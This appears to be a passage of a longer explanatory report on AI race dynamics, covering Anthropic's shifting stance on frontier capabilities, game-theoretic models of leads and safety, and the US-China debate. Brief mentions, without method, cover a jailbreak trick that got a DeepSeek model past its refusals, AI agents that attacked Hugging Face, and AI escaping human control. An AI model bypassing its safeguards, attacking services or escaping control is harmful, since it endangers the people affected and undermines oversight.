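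Some people outside the company understood this as a promise. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that the best version beat other companies' models on most common tests. Critics cited Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei had given Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was never a hard public commitment, but faults Anthropic for not clearing up the confusion.

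Others defended the launch. *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that people who worry mainly about future superintelligence should be glad Anthropic released Claude 3, though a commenter accused the company's staff in reply of lying about their plans. Another participant remembered a looser policy of thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities when safety research needed it. Some pointed out that Claude 3 was comparable to a model OpenAI had released a year earlier. Accounts of what Amodei told Moskovitz rest on memory. The 2023 statement did not promise to stay behind anyone, but it could easily have led a reader to expect more restraint than Anthropic showed a year later.

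Fortune reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors continued. This is the argument from inaction risk, which assumes that Anthropic's own training does little to speed up those competitors.

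Several people who left the company that year doubted this kind of reasoning. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after only four months at Anthropic, writing that its staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first", as Nolan reports. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, responded in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to praise it.

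Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much.

The most detailed account of how this happened is Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic for nearly two years and led a research infrastructure team, writes that the company at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Zarkesh attributes this change to good intentions. To people who believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and they find it hard to accept any safety measure that might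 make it lose the lead.

Zarkesh also thinks this belief makes Anthropic's staff suspicious of good behaviour elsewhere. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), an article about the letter on the Chinese site DoNews, gives the example of OpenAI publishing data from its model training, which people at Anthropic could more easily see as a competitive tactic than as an attempt to cooperate. The article also reports Zarkesh's claims that Anthropic's progress may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and may speed up Chinese AI through distillation. Zarkesh knows Anthropic's reasoning first-hand, but has less direct knowledge of why its rivals act as they do. The letter also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next model.

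### Leading while pushing less

A developer that wants the benefits of a lead could try to avoid provoking its rivals. Anthropic has at various times held back models from release, aimed to stay just behind the frontier, and published its safety research but not its capabilities research.

In the discussion of Anthropic's 2023 statement, one commenter ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up the field. Building nothing speeds it up least, followed by building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers with a lot of publicity. By this ranking, Anthropic showed real restraint with Claude in 2022.

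But complete secrecy is hard. Another commenter saw a 30% chance that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. In that case, withholding Claude failed to keep the pressure off OpenAI. Otherwise, it may have delayed the public excitement about chatbots by several months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Withholding a model also doesn't stop work on the next one. In 2026 OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 28 August, before Astra's public release, it began training a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan. A developer that withholds a model may get further ahead in private while its rivals guess at what it has, which could alarm them more than a product they can test. The public also can't use the model to defend its software. A short delay to let defenders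 repair their systems avoids some of these problems, but rivals learn of the model when the defenders do.

Staying just behind the frontier should provoke rivals less, since the follower never shows them anything new. In 2023 an Anthropic employee reportedly said the company aimed to do this while staying close enough for its safety research to be relevant. The case for staying close is fairly strong. Anthropic argued that some dangers appear only in models near human ability, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic must do to succeed at safety, likewise says that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. A skeptic in a 2023 discussion preferred that developers stop scaling and work out how GPT-4's abilities had emerged from GPT-3's. The skeptic saw little reason to expect developers to understand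 stronger models if they couldn't explain the ones they already had.

But a close follower still puts pressure on the leader. A company with a rival one month behind can't spend two months testing a model without losing its lead. The follower also competes for chips and staff, and its revenue still encourages investors. To avoid pressuring the leader, it might have to stay too far behind to study the most dangerous models. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, a developer also can't control its exact position. A training run that goes better than expected could put it in front, and it would then have to hold the model back or give up its policy of staying behind. It would also be relying on whichever company is ahead to be careful, which Karnofsky's plan tries to avoid.

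Publishing only safety research is the least burdensome of these policies, and it helps rivals make their models safer, but it is hard to decide which research counts as safety research. Anthropic divides its work into capabilities research, new methods for training models to behave well, and tests of whether those methods work. Publishing the tests probably does little to speed up the field. But the training methods include RLHF, which made models much more useful. Anthropic defends RLHF as safety research partly because later safety methods built on it. A developer could decide case by case, based on how much a method would help rivals build better products and how soon they would find it anyway. But its researchers would be judging their own work, and most of them would like to publish.

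This policy also doesn't address most of what has made rivals hurry. Google reacted to ChatGPT's popularity, and OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3. A company that published nothing about capabilities but sold the best model would give its competitors the same reasons to catch up.

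## What formal models of races say about leads

Only a few episodes show rivals reacting to a leader, and each had several causes. Game theory lets us study one cause at a time. A modeller writes down what each developer wants, knows and can do, then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. These models can show what has to be true for a lead to make the leader more careful, and in some of them a lead makes the leader less careful. They can't be used to measure how dangerous the real race is, because the modeller picks the numbers.

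### A lead that pays for safety

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team starts with a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

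Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The trailing team stays behind as long as

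*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. At 0.6, the trailing team's expected payoff is 0.3 whether or not it overtakes. If the leader chose 0.8, the trailing team would get 0.4 by losing and 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

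If the lead is the same but enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the teams are tied, both drop all precautions and disaster is certain, even if they dislike each other only slightly.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between developers improves safety as much as doubling the lead. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Trying to double a lead may alarm rivals, but building trust probably won't.

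### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that ability matters more, compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
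|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. If it would have won anyway, cutting corners only makes its own AI more dangerous. Two teams that know they are close can see how little it would take to get in front, and each undercuts the other on safety until hardly any is left. But with less enmity, as in the second row, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a team that can see it is well ahead has no reason to take risks.

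This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck play a part, so a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is then often safer than private knowledge. According to the published version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, when capabilities are revealed, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart and harder if they learn that they are close.

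Real AI development involves a lot of luck, as Google's brief return to first place suggests, so the less decisive kind of race seems the better guide. Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, partly because losers tend to take the fewest precautions. A leader's caution therefore protects people less than the original model implies.

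A large lead may not make a hostile rival more cautious either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a country that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, if it is weak or only moderately hostile. According to a summary by Emery and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the model that gives the formula *D*/*e*, by contrast, a wider lead always helps.

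### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In the models by Armstrong et al. and Emery et al., teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a standstill to full speed. The model also has a *safety threshold*, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, which rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed.

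There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold. It continues during a pause, because the dangerous system still exists, and ends only when safety catches up.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The firms care about nothing else, so any restraint in the model comes from self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour:

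- Under *racing*, both firms always go at full speed.
- Under *pacing*, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the threshold, but then it pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, they rise together at the threshold's speed.

The comparison is easy to compute in one of the paper's examples, where the threshold rises at half of full speed. Each unit of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If two firms tied at the threshold pace together, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no danger, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current rate of profit.

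If they race together, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard adds to the discount rate. With a constant hazard *h*, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + *h*).

| Hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

The boundaries between these regions are at hazards of 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing even when both firms do it, so neither has a reason to hold back. Above 1, a firm at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

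Between the boundaries, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Each has to expect the other to respond. One way to sustain pacing is a threat, understood by both firms, that if either stops pacing, both will race forever.

Faster safety research makes firms more willing to slow down, because a firm that slows to the threshold's speed gives up less growth. If the threshold rose at 80% of full speed instead of half, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 would no longer rule out pacing.

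These numbers don't translate directly into years or dollars. If firms discount profits at 10% a year, one unit of time is 30 years, and the profits of two racing firms grow by only about 3% a year. Fudenberg and Koh assume profits grow more slowly than the discount rate so that the discounted total stays finite, but investors in AI companies expect much faster growth. The model is more useful for its reasoning than for estimating how much danger would persuade real companies to slow down.

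### Why a large lead can make pacing harder

Suppose the hazard is 0.9, and one firm is at the threshold while its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then slows to that speed too, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth only 0.340, so the leader does better by never slowing.

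The size of the lead matters because a leader that waits for its rival gives up the whole lead. With the same formula, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would rather race forever, even against a rival that would reciprocate, because waiting would take too long and its extra profits would shrink the whole time. The leader will wait only for a rival close behind, which gives the rival a reason to hurry. At a hazard of 1.2, however, the leader slows down no matter how far ahead it is.

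In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down ends up sharing the market. This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader uses part of its lead for safety and still wins.

A leader that starts above the threshold may choose to race a little further before it pauses. The extra capability earns it more during the pause but also makes the pause more dangerous. When the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the leader gains nothing by delaying the pause, and it either pauses at once or races forever.

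Firms can also wait too long to pause. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms pause if they are no more than about 0.06 above the threshold. Beyond that, they keep racing, because they would be exposed to the danger for too long before safety caught up. The pacing pattern therefore doesn't help firms whose systems are already far ahead of safety research.

### When firms hide their progress

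Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. If the firms have an understanding to pace themselves, one of them can break it and race for the length of the delay before the other notices. By the time the other responds, the firm that broke the understanding has built a lead it can keep.

In the example with a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Breaking the understanding is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if it takes 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if it takes a full unit. Pacing and breaking the understanding are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61, so pacing can't last if firms hide their progress for longer than that. At low hazards, pacing fails whatever the delay, and at high hazards it lasts whatever the delay.

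American developers often keep their best models internal for months, so this delay occurs in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their research from the inside.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies slow detection in a model where a firm that stops can't start again. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If neither can quickly see whether the other has stopped, the result is a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

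Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about capabilities, while Armstrong and colleagues warn against it. The main reason, according to *Racing to Ruin*, is that Armstrong's teams choose once, so they can't observe each other and respond. Learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know from the start where they stand, but they need to learn whether the other has kept to the agreed speed.

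Telling several evenly matched companies exactly how close they are might speed them up if they have no agreement to limit their pace. Once they have one, each needs some way to check that the others are keeping to it. An inspector could confirm, without publishing anyone's test scores, that no company has gone faster than agreed. That would give the companies most of the assurance they need, with less temptation to speed up.

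### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

Tan argues that the prospect of an AI disaster that would hurt everyone may have no effect on a race that has already started, though many people expect it to restrain everyone. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI, and the first to do so takes the prize. The disaster harms both players equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose deploying costs 10, a disaster would cost each player 100, the prize is worth *V*, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. A player that deploys has an expected payoff of 0.8*V* − 20 − 10. If it waits, the other player deploys, leaving it with an expected payoff of −20. Both payoffs include the expected loss of 20 from a disaster, so that loss cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever *V* is more than 12.5.

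But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. When the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, both players hurry to deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the range would run from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the range without making either player less willing to deploy.

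A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%. By going first, it avoids an extra expected loss of 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so it would deploy even an AI that had no commercial value to it. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It is the argument from inaction risk in mathematical form, and if each player believes it is the safer one, both speed up.

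Sharing the prize can remove the suicide region. If the second player received 40% of the prize in the example, the two limits would meet at 62.5, and neither player would deploy at an expected loss. Legal liability for unsafe deployment would also help, though courts could hardly enforce it after the worst disasters.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that when one player waits, the other immediately deploys an AI that is equally likely to cause a disaster. Tan defends this assumption for the last stage of a race, when rivals accelerate by default, and contrasts it with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the stage before a race begins. In their model, cooperation can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the disaster no longer cancels out.

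Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about countries. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that paused has none. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can. Whether the countries race or pause depends on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely.

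Their formulas give the results below when losing safely is worth nothing and ability matters much more than luck. In the last column, the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both countries do the same thing.

| Cost of a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely | Tie | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2.5 | Both race or both pause | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
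| 4 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the cost is 2.5, the laggard takes advantage of the frontrunner's caution and has a 38% chance of winning. Because only the laggard takes risks, the chance of a catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% in a mutual race and zero if two tied countries trusted each other enough to pause. When the cost is 4, a clear lead removes the need for trust, because the frontrunner pauses whatever happens and the laggard would rather pause too.

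If a catastrophe means human extinction, a multiple of 10 seems low, so both countries in the model should pause. But countries respond to how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated may act as if the multiple were 1. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but these are indirect evidence of what governments would give up. The 15% figure is a rough judgement based on surveys of researchers.

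### Two rivals or many

A company's lead over its closest rival is a poor measure of how many others are just behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67% when every team knows the others' capabilities. But adding teams can lower the chance when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the same increase in teams lowers it from 3% to just over 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

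In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though the expected value of succeeding has become negative. Each would suffer from a disaster whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but in this model it applies only when there are many firms.

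That critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources is dangerous. More resources always bring powerful AI sooner. According to a summary from Bueno de Mesquita's school, UChicago Harris (2026), they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed. Restricting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms, while reducing the number of competitors would look better. Also according to the summary, if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

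*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies some of these effects. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but every lab wants to arrive early to improve its chance of winning a commercial prize.

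| | Length of the period | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The other rows follow from these assumptions and from further guesses about safety research. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%. If the assumed chance is below about 12%, no version of the prize can explain why labs would race as fast as the model assumes.

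The results show that competition can make a lab much less willing to delay for safety. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard. A racing lab would accept the same delay only if it removed at least 8.3 points. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two labs bear the remainder.

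In this model, a lead raises a lab's chance of winning the prize by less than one might expect. Three evenly matched labs each have about a 33% chance. A lab that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance, and a lab that arrives three months before them has about a 38% chance. Three months is a typical lead in today's industry, so labs in the model take large risks to gain about five percentage points.

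In Gan's model, one lab's restraint helps a little. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. Gan also finds that smaller acts of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps. This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result.

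More safety spending doesn't fully solve the problem either. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing labs would go faster, and the chance of a catastrophe would still be 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

The labs would also slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, since none could then get ahead. But in practice publication comes with delays, and foreign rivals can read it too. A lab that kept its best ideas to itself would also restart the race. The result is still a useful counterpoint to the argument for leads, because the labs in this model race as hard as they do only when a lead is possible.

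### How the answers compare

The table summarises how developers behave in each model when they are far apart, close together or level.

| Model | Large lead | Small lead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with known capabilities | Complete safety once the lead equals the enmity | Safety in proportion to the lead | No safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh, starting at the threshold | Leader slows down only if the hazard is high | Leader may let its rival catch up, then both pace | Racing at low hazard, pacing at high hazard, either in between |
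| Tan | Not modelled | Not modelled | Early deployment, even at an expected loss |
| Roussel and colleagues | Leader pauses, and so does the laggard if a catastrophe would cost over four times what winning is worth | Much like a tie | Racing at low perceived cost, pausing at high cost, either in between |
| Gan | Better odds of the prize, with no result for speed | Slightly better odds, with no result for speed | Racing, with more risk as labs are added |
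| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Compares numbers of firms, not leads | Compares numbers of firms, not leads | More speed and less safety as firms are added |

The most consistent result is that developers take fewer risks when coming first (variously modelled as enmity, winner's advantage or prize) is worth less to them. Agreements to share the benefits of AI would therefore reduce risk-taking in most of these models, including those in which a longer lead would not.

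Whether a longer lead helps depends first on whether the leader can be careful without losing it. If the leader can spend a few months on safety and still be ahead, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, a longer lead allows more safety work. If slowing down lets a rival catch up and take a share of the profits, a longer lead gives the leader more to lose. A company whose main concern is safety might accept that loss, but one that answers to shareholders would find it harder.

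It also matters whether rivals can see and respond to what the leader does. Restraint is pointless in Tan's model because the other player deploys anyway, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it can lead both firms to slow down. This matters most for developers only a few months apart, each of which could race or slow down depending on what it expects of the others.

None of these models includes the main benefit Karnofsky expects from a lead, which is that safe systems can defend people against unsafe ones. In Armstrong's and Roussel's models, the race ends when somebody wins, so a safe winner removes all further danger by assumption. Gan also stops counting the danger once AI surpasses human experts, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a capable system above the threshold can only add to the hazard. The models that favour waiting understate the value of a lead if safe AI makes later systems less dangerous,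 while the models that end with a safe winner overstate it if safe AI doesn't have that effect.

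## Leads between states

Most race models treat the players as interchangeable, but people who want the United States to stay ahead of China think it matters who leads. They expect democracies to use powerful AI better than an authoritarian government would, and they think a country with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful. Critics reply that pursuing such a lead as fast as possible would make China hurry too, and might even start a war.

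### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a US lead in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive military advantage, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. He also suggested that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to improve safety, by doing extra alignment work when AI was improving itself fastest (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

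Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies later that year and expanded the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Amodei wants membership to be so attractive that other countries meet the standards to join, ideally until every country has. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

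Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead over China by 2028, partly for safety reasons. It argues that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to skip pre-release tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Amodei made a similar point to ChinaTalk in 2025, saying that two evenly matched countries would both find it rational to keep pushing AI forward.

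The US government wants a lead too, but mostly for reasons other than safety. When President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had said that winning meant the United States would remain the dominant power of the 21st century (Fox Business, *China closes gap in AI model development*). Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that some of it can be used to make AI safer. A government that values the lead for its own sake has much less reason to use any of it that way.

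The safety case therefore holds only if a lead brings lasting power, the leader uses that power well, and the leader gives up some of the lead for safety.

### Does a lead bring lasting power?

Bauschard's question about what the leader leads in matters most here. Bauschard gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. That would be a serious advantage, but it would come from a specific gap in cyber ability that China could use at scale, rather than from a higher place in a general ranking.

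Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first is enough for a country to dominate its rivals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) They imagine AI development as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but probably couldn't dominate one at level 29. To get 15 levels ahead, it would have to stop its rival from copying its work, stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. They put AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a separate five-level scale, where level 5 means protection against the most capable states.

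Rapid self-improvement could create a gap that large. But it would also make people more likely to lose control of the leading system, and then no country would have the advantage.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. Some analysts worry that AI could overcome this obstacle by finding a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or by running an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence made them. Nobody can settle this by experiment, and a government might act on the worry even if Fearon is right.

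The size of the lead also matters. Most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. Anthropic's target is one to two years, and Amodei assumes three in his comparison with the Marines. A month's lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster, so Anthropic's target could be enough if AI progress doubled in speed. At the present pace, a seven-month lead seems to give a head start but not lasting dominance.

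### Would the leader use it well?

Anthropic's evidence that American developers are safer mostly concerns safeguards against misuse. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. But such tests don't measure a system's own aims, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an American company.

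A democratic government could also turn a lead against its own people. Amodei warns of drone armies that would obey unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse, and of AI that could work out the private details of every citizen's life from data on sale today. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying data to get around privacy law. He doubts it is safe to leave AI entirely to either governments or companies. His argument for a democratic lead is therefore partly an argument for reforms that the United States has not yet made.

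Bauschard argues that Amodei's September essay contradicts itself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would stay under the control of the state that built it. Amodei could fairly reply that both dangers are possible and that he has to plan for each. But then a Chinese lead looks less like certain domination and more like one of several bad outcomes.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

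In September Amodei proposed that democracies slow down together. He said they could slow only as much as their lead allowed, and should keep that lead "as large as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

In 2025, Sacks thought the United States was perhaps three to six months ahead. By 2026 he had raised his estimate to six to nine months, but he was no more willing to give up any of that lead. He still concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

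Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. People who fear losing look beyond frontier AI for hidden Chinese advantages. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a lack of chips. If they can always find another advantage to worry about, no lead will feel large enough to give some of it up.

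### What racing does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that safety researchers need advanced models, to study and to use as assistants, but argue that this is a reason not to race. If racing doubles the speed of development, each model is at the frontier for only half as long, so researchers learn less from it before the next one arrives. Laws and institutions can't speed up to match, and secrecy makes public debate harder.

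Racing also makes safety tests less useful. A test can show that the next system would be too dangerous to build, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A country that has decided it must win may build the system despite the result.

Supporters of a lead can answer that the last few months matter most. Suppose the United States would reach dangerous AI in four years at an ordinary pace and in two if it raced, while China would take three. At the ordinary pace, the United States gets there a year after China. If it races, it has less time with each earlier model but gains a year for safety work on the final one. But if China also speeds up and takes two years, the United States loses time with the earlier models without gaining the extra year.

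Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country, but only their order matters.

| | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With doubts about lasting dominance added | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

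In the first two rows, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this stops being true in the third row, but even there racing is better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. Holding back becomes the better choice only if shared restraint brings an extra benefit, which they expect from cooperation on safety. If that benefit raised the value of "neither races" from 3 to 4, a country should hold back whenever it thought its rival more than 50% likely to do the same.

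Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no real opponent is certain to race, and that a country makes its opponent more likely to race by racing itself. They don't say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating because stronger reasons for racing also make the race more dangerous. A country has reason to race if it believes that the winner gets a decisive military advantage. But if that is true and both sides know it, the one that is behind has an equally strong reason to attack before the other finishes. Katzke and Futerman add that the race could end in loss of control, or in a victory that destroys democracy at home. Their argument is weaker against someone who wants a lead of a few months for safety testing and doesn't expect to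 dominate anyone.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. They are cautious about the risk of war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

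They also suggest that the United States could share alignment methods with its rivals without giving up its lead, since no country gains when a rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How China sees the race

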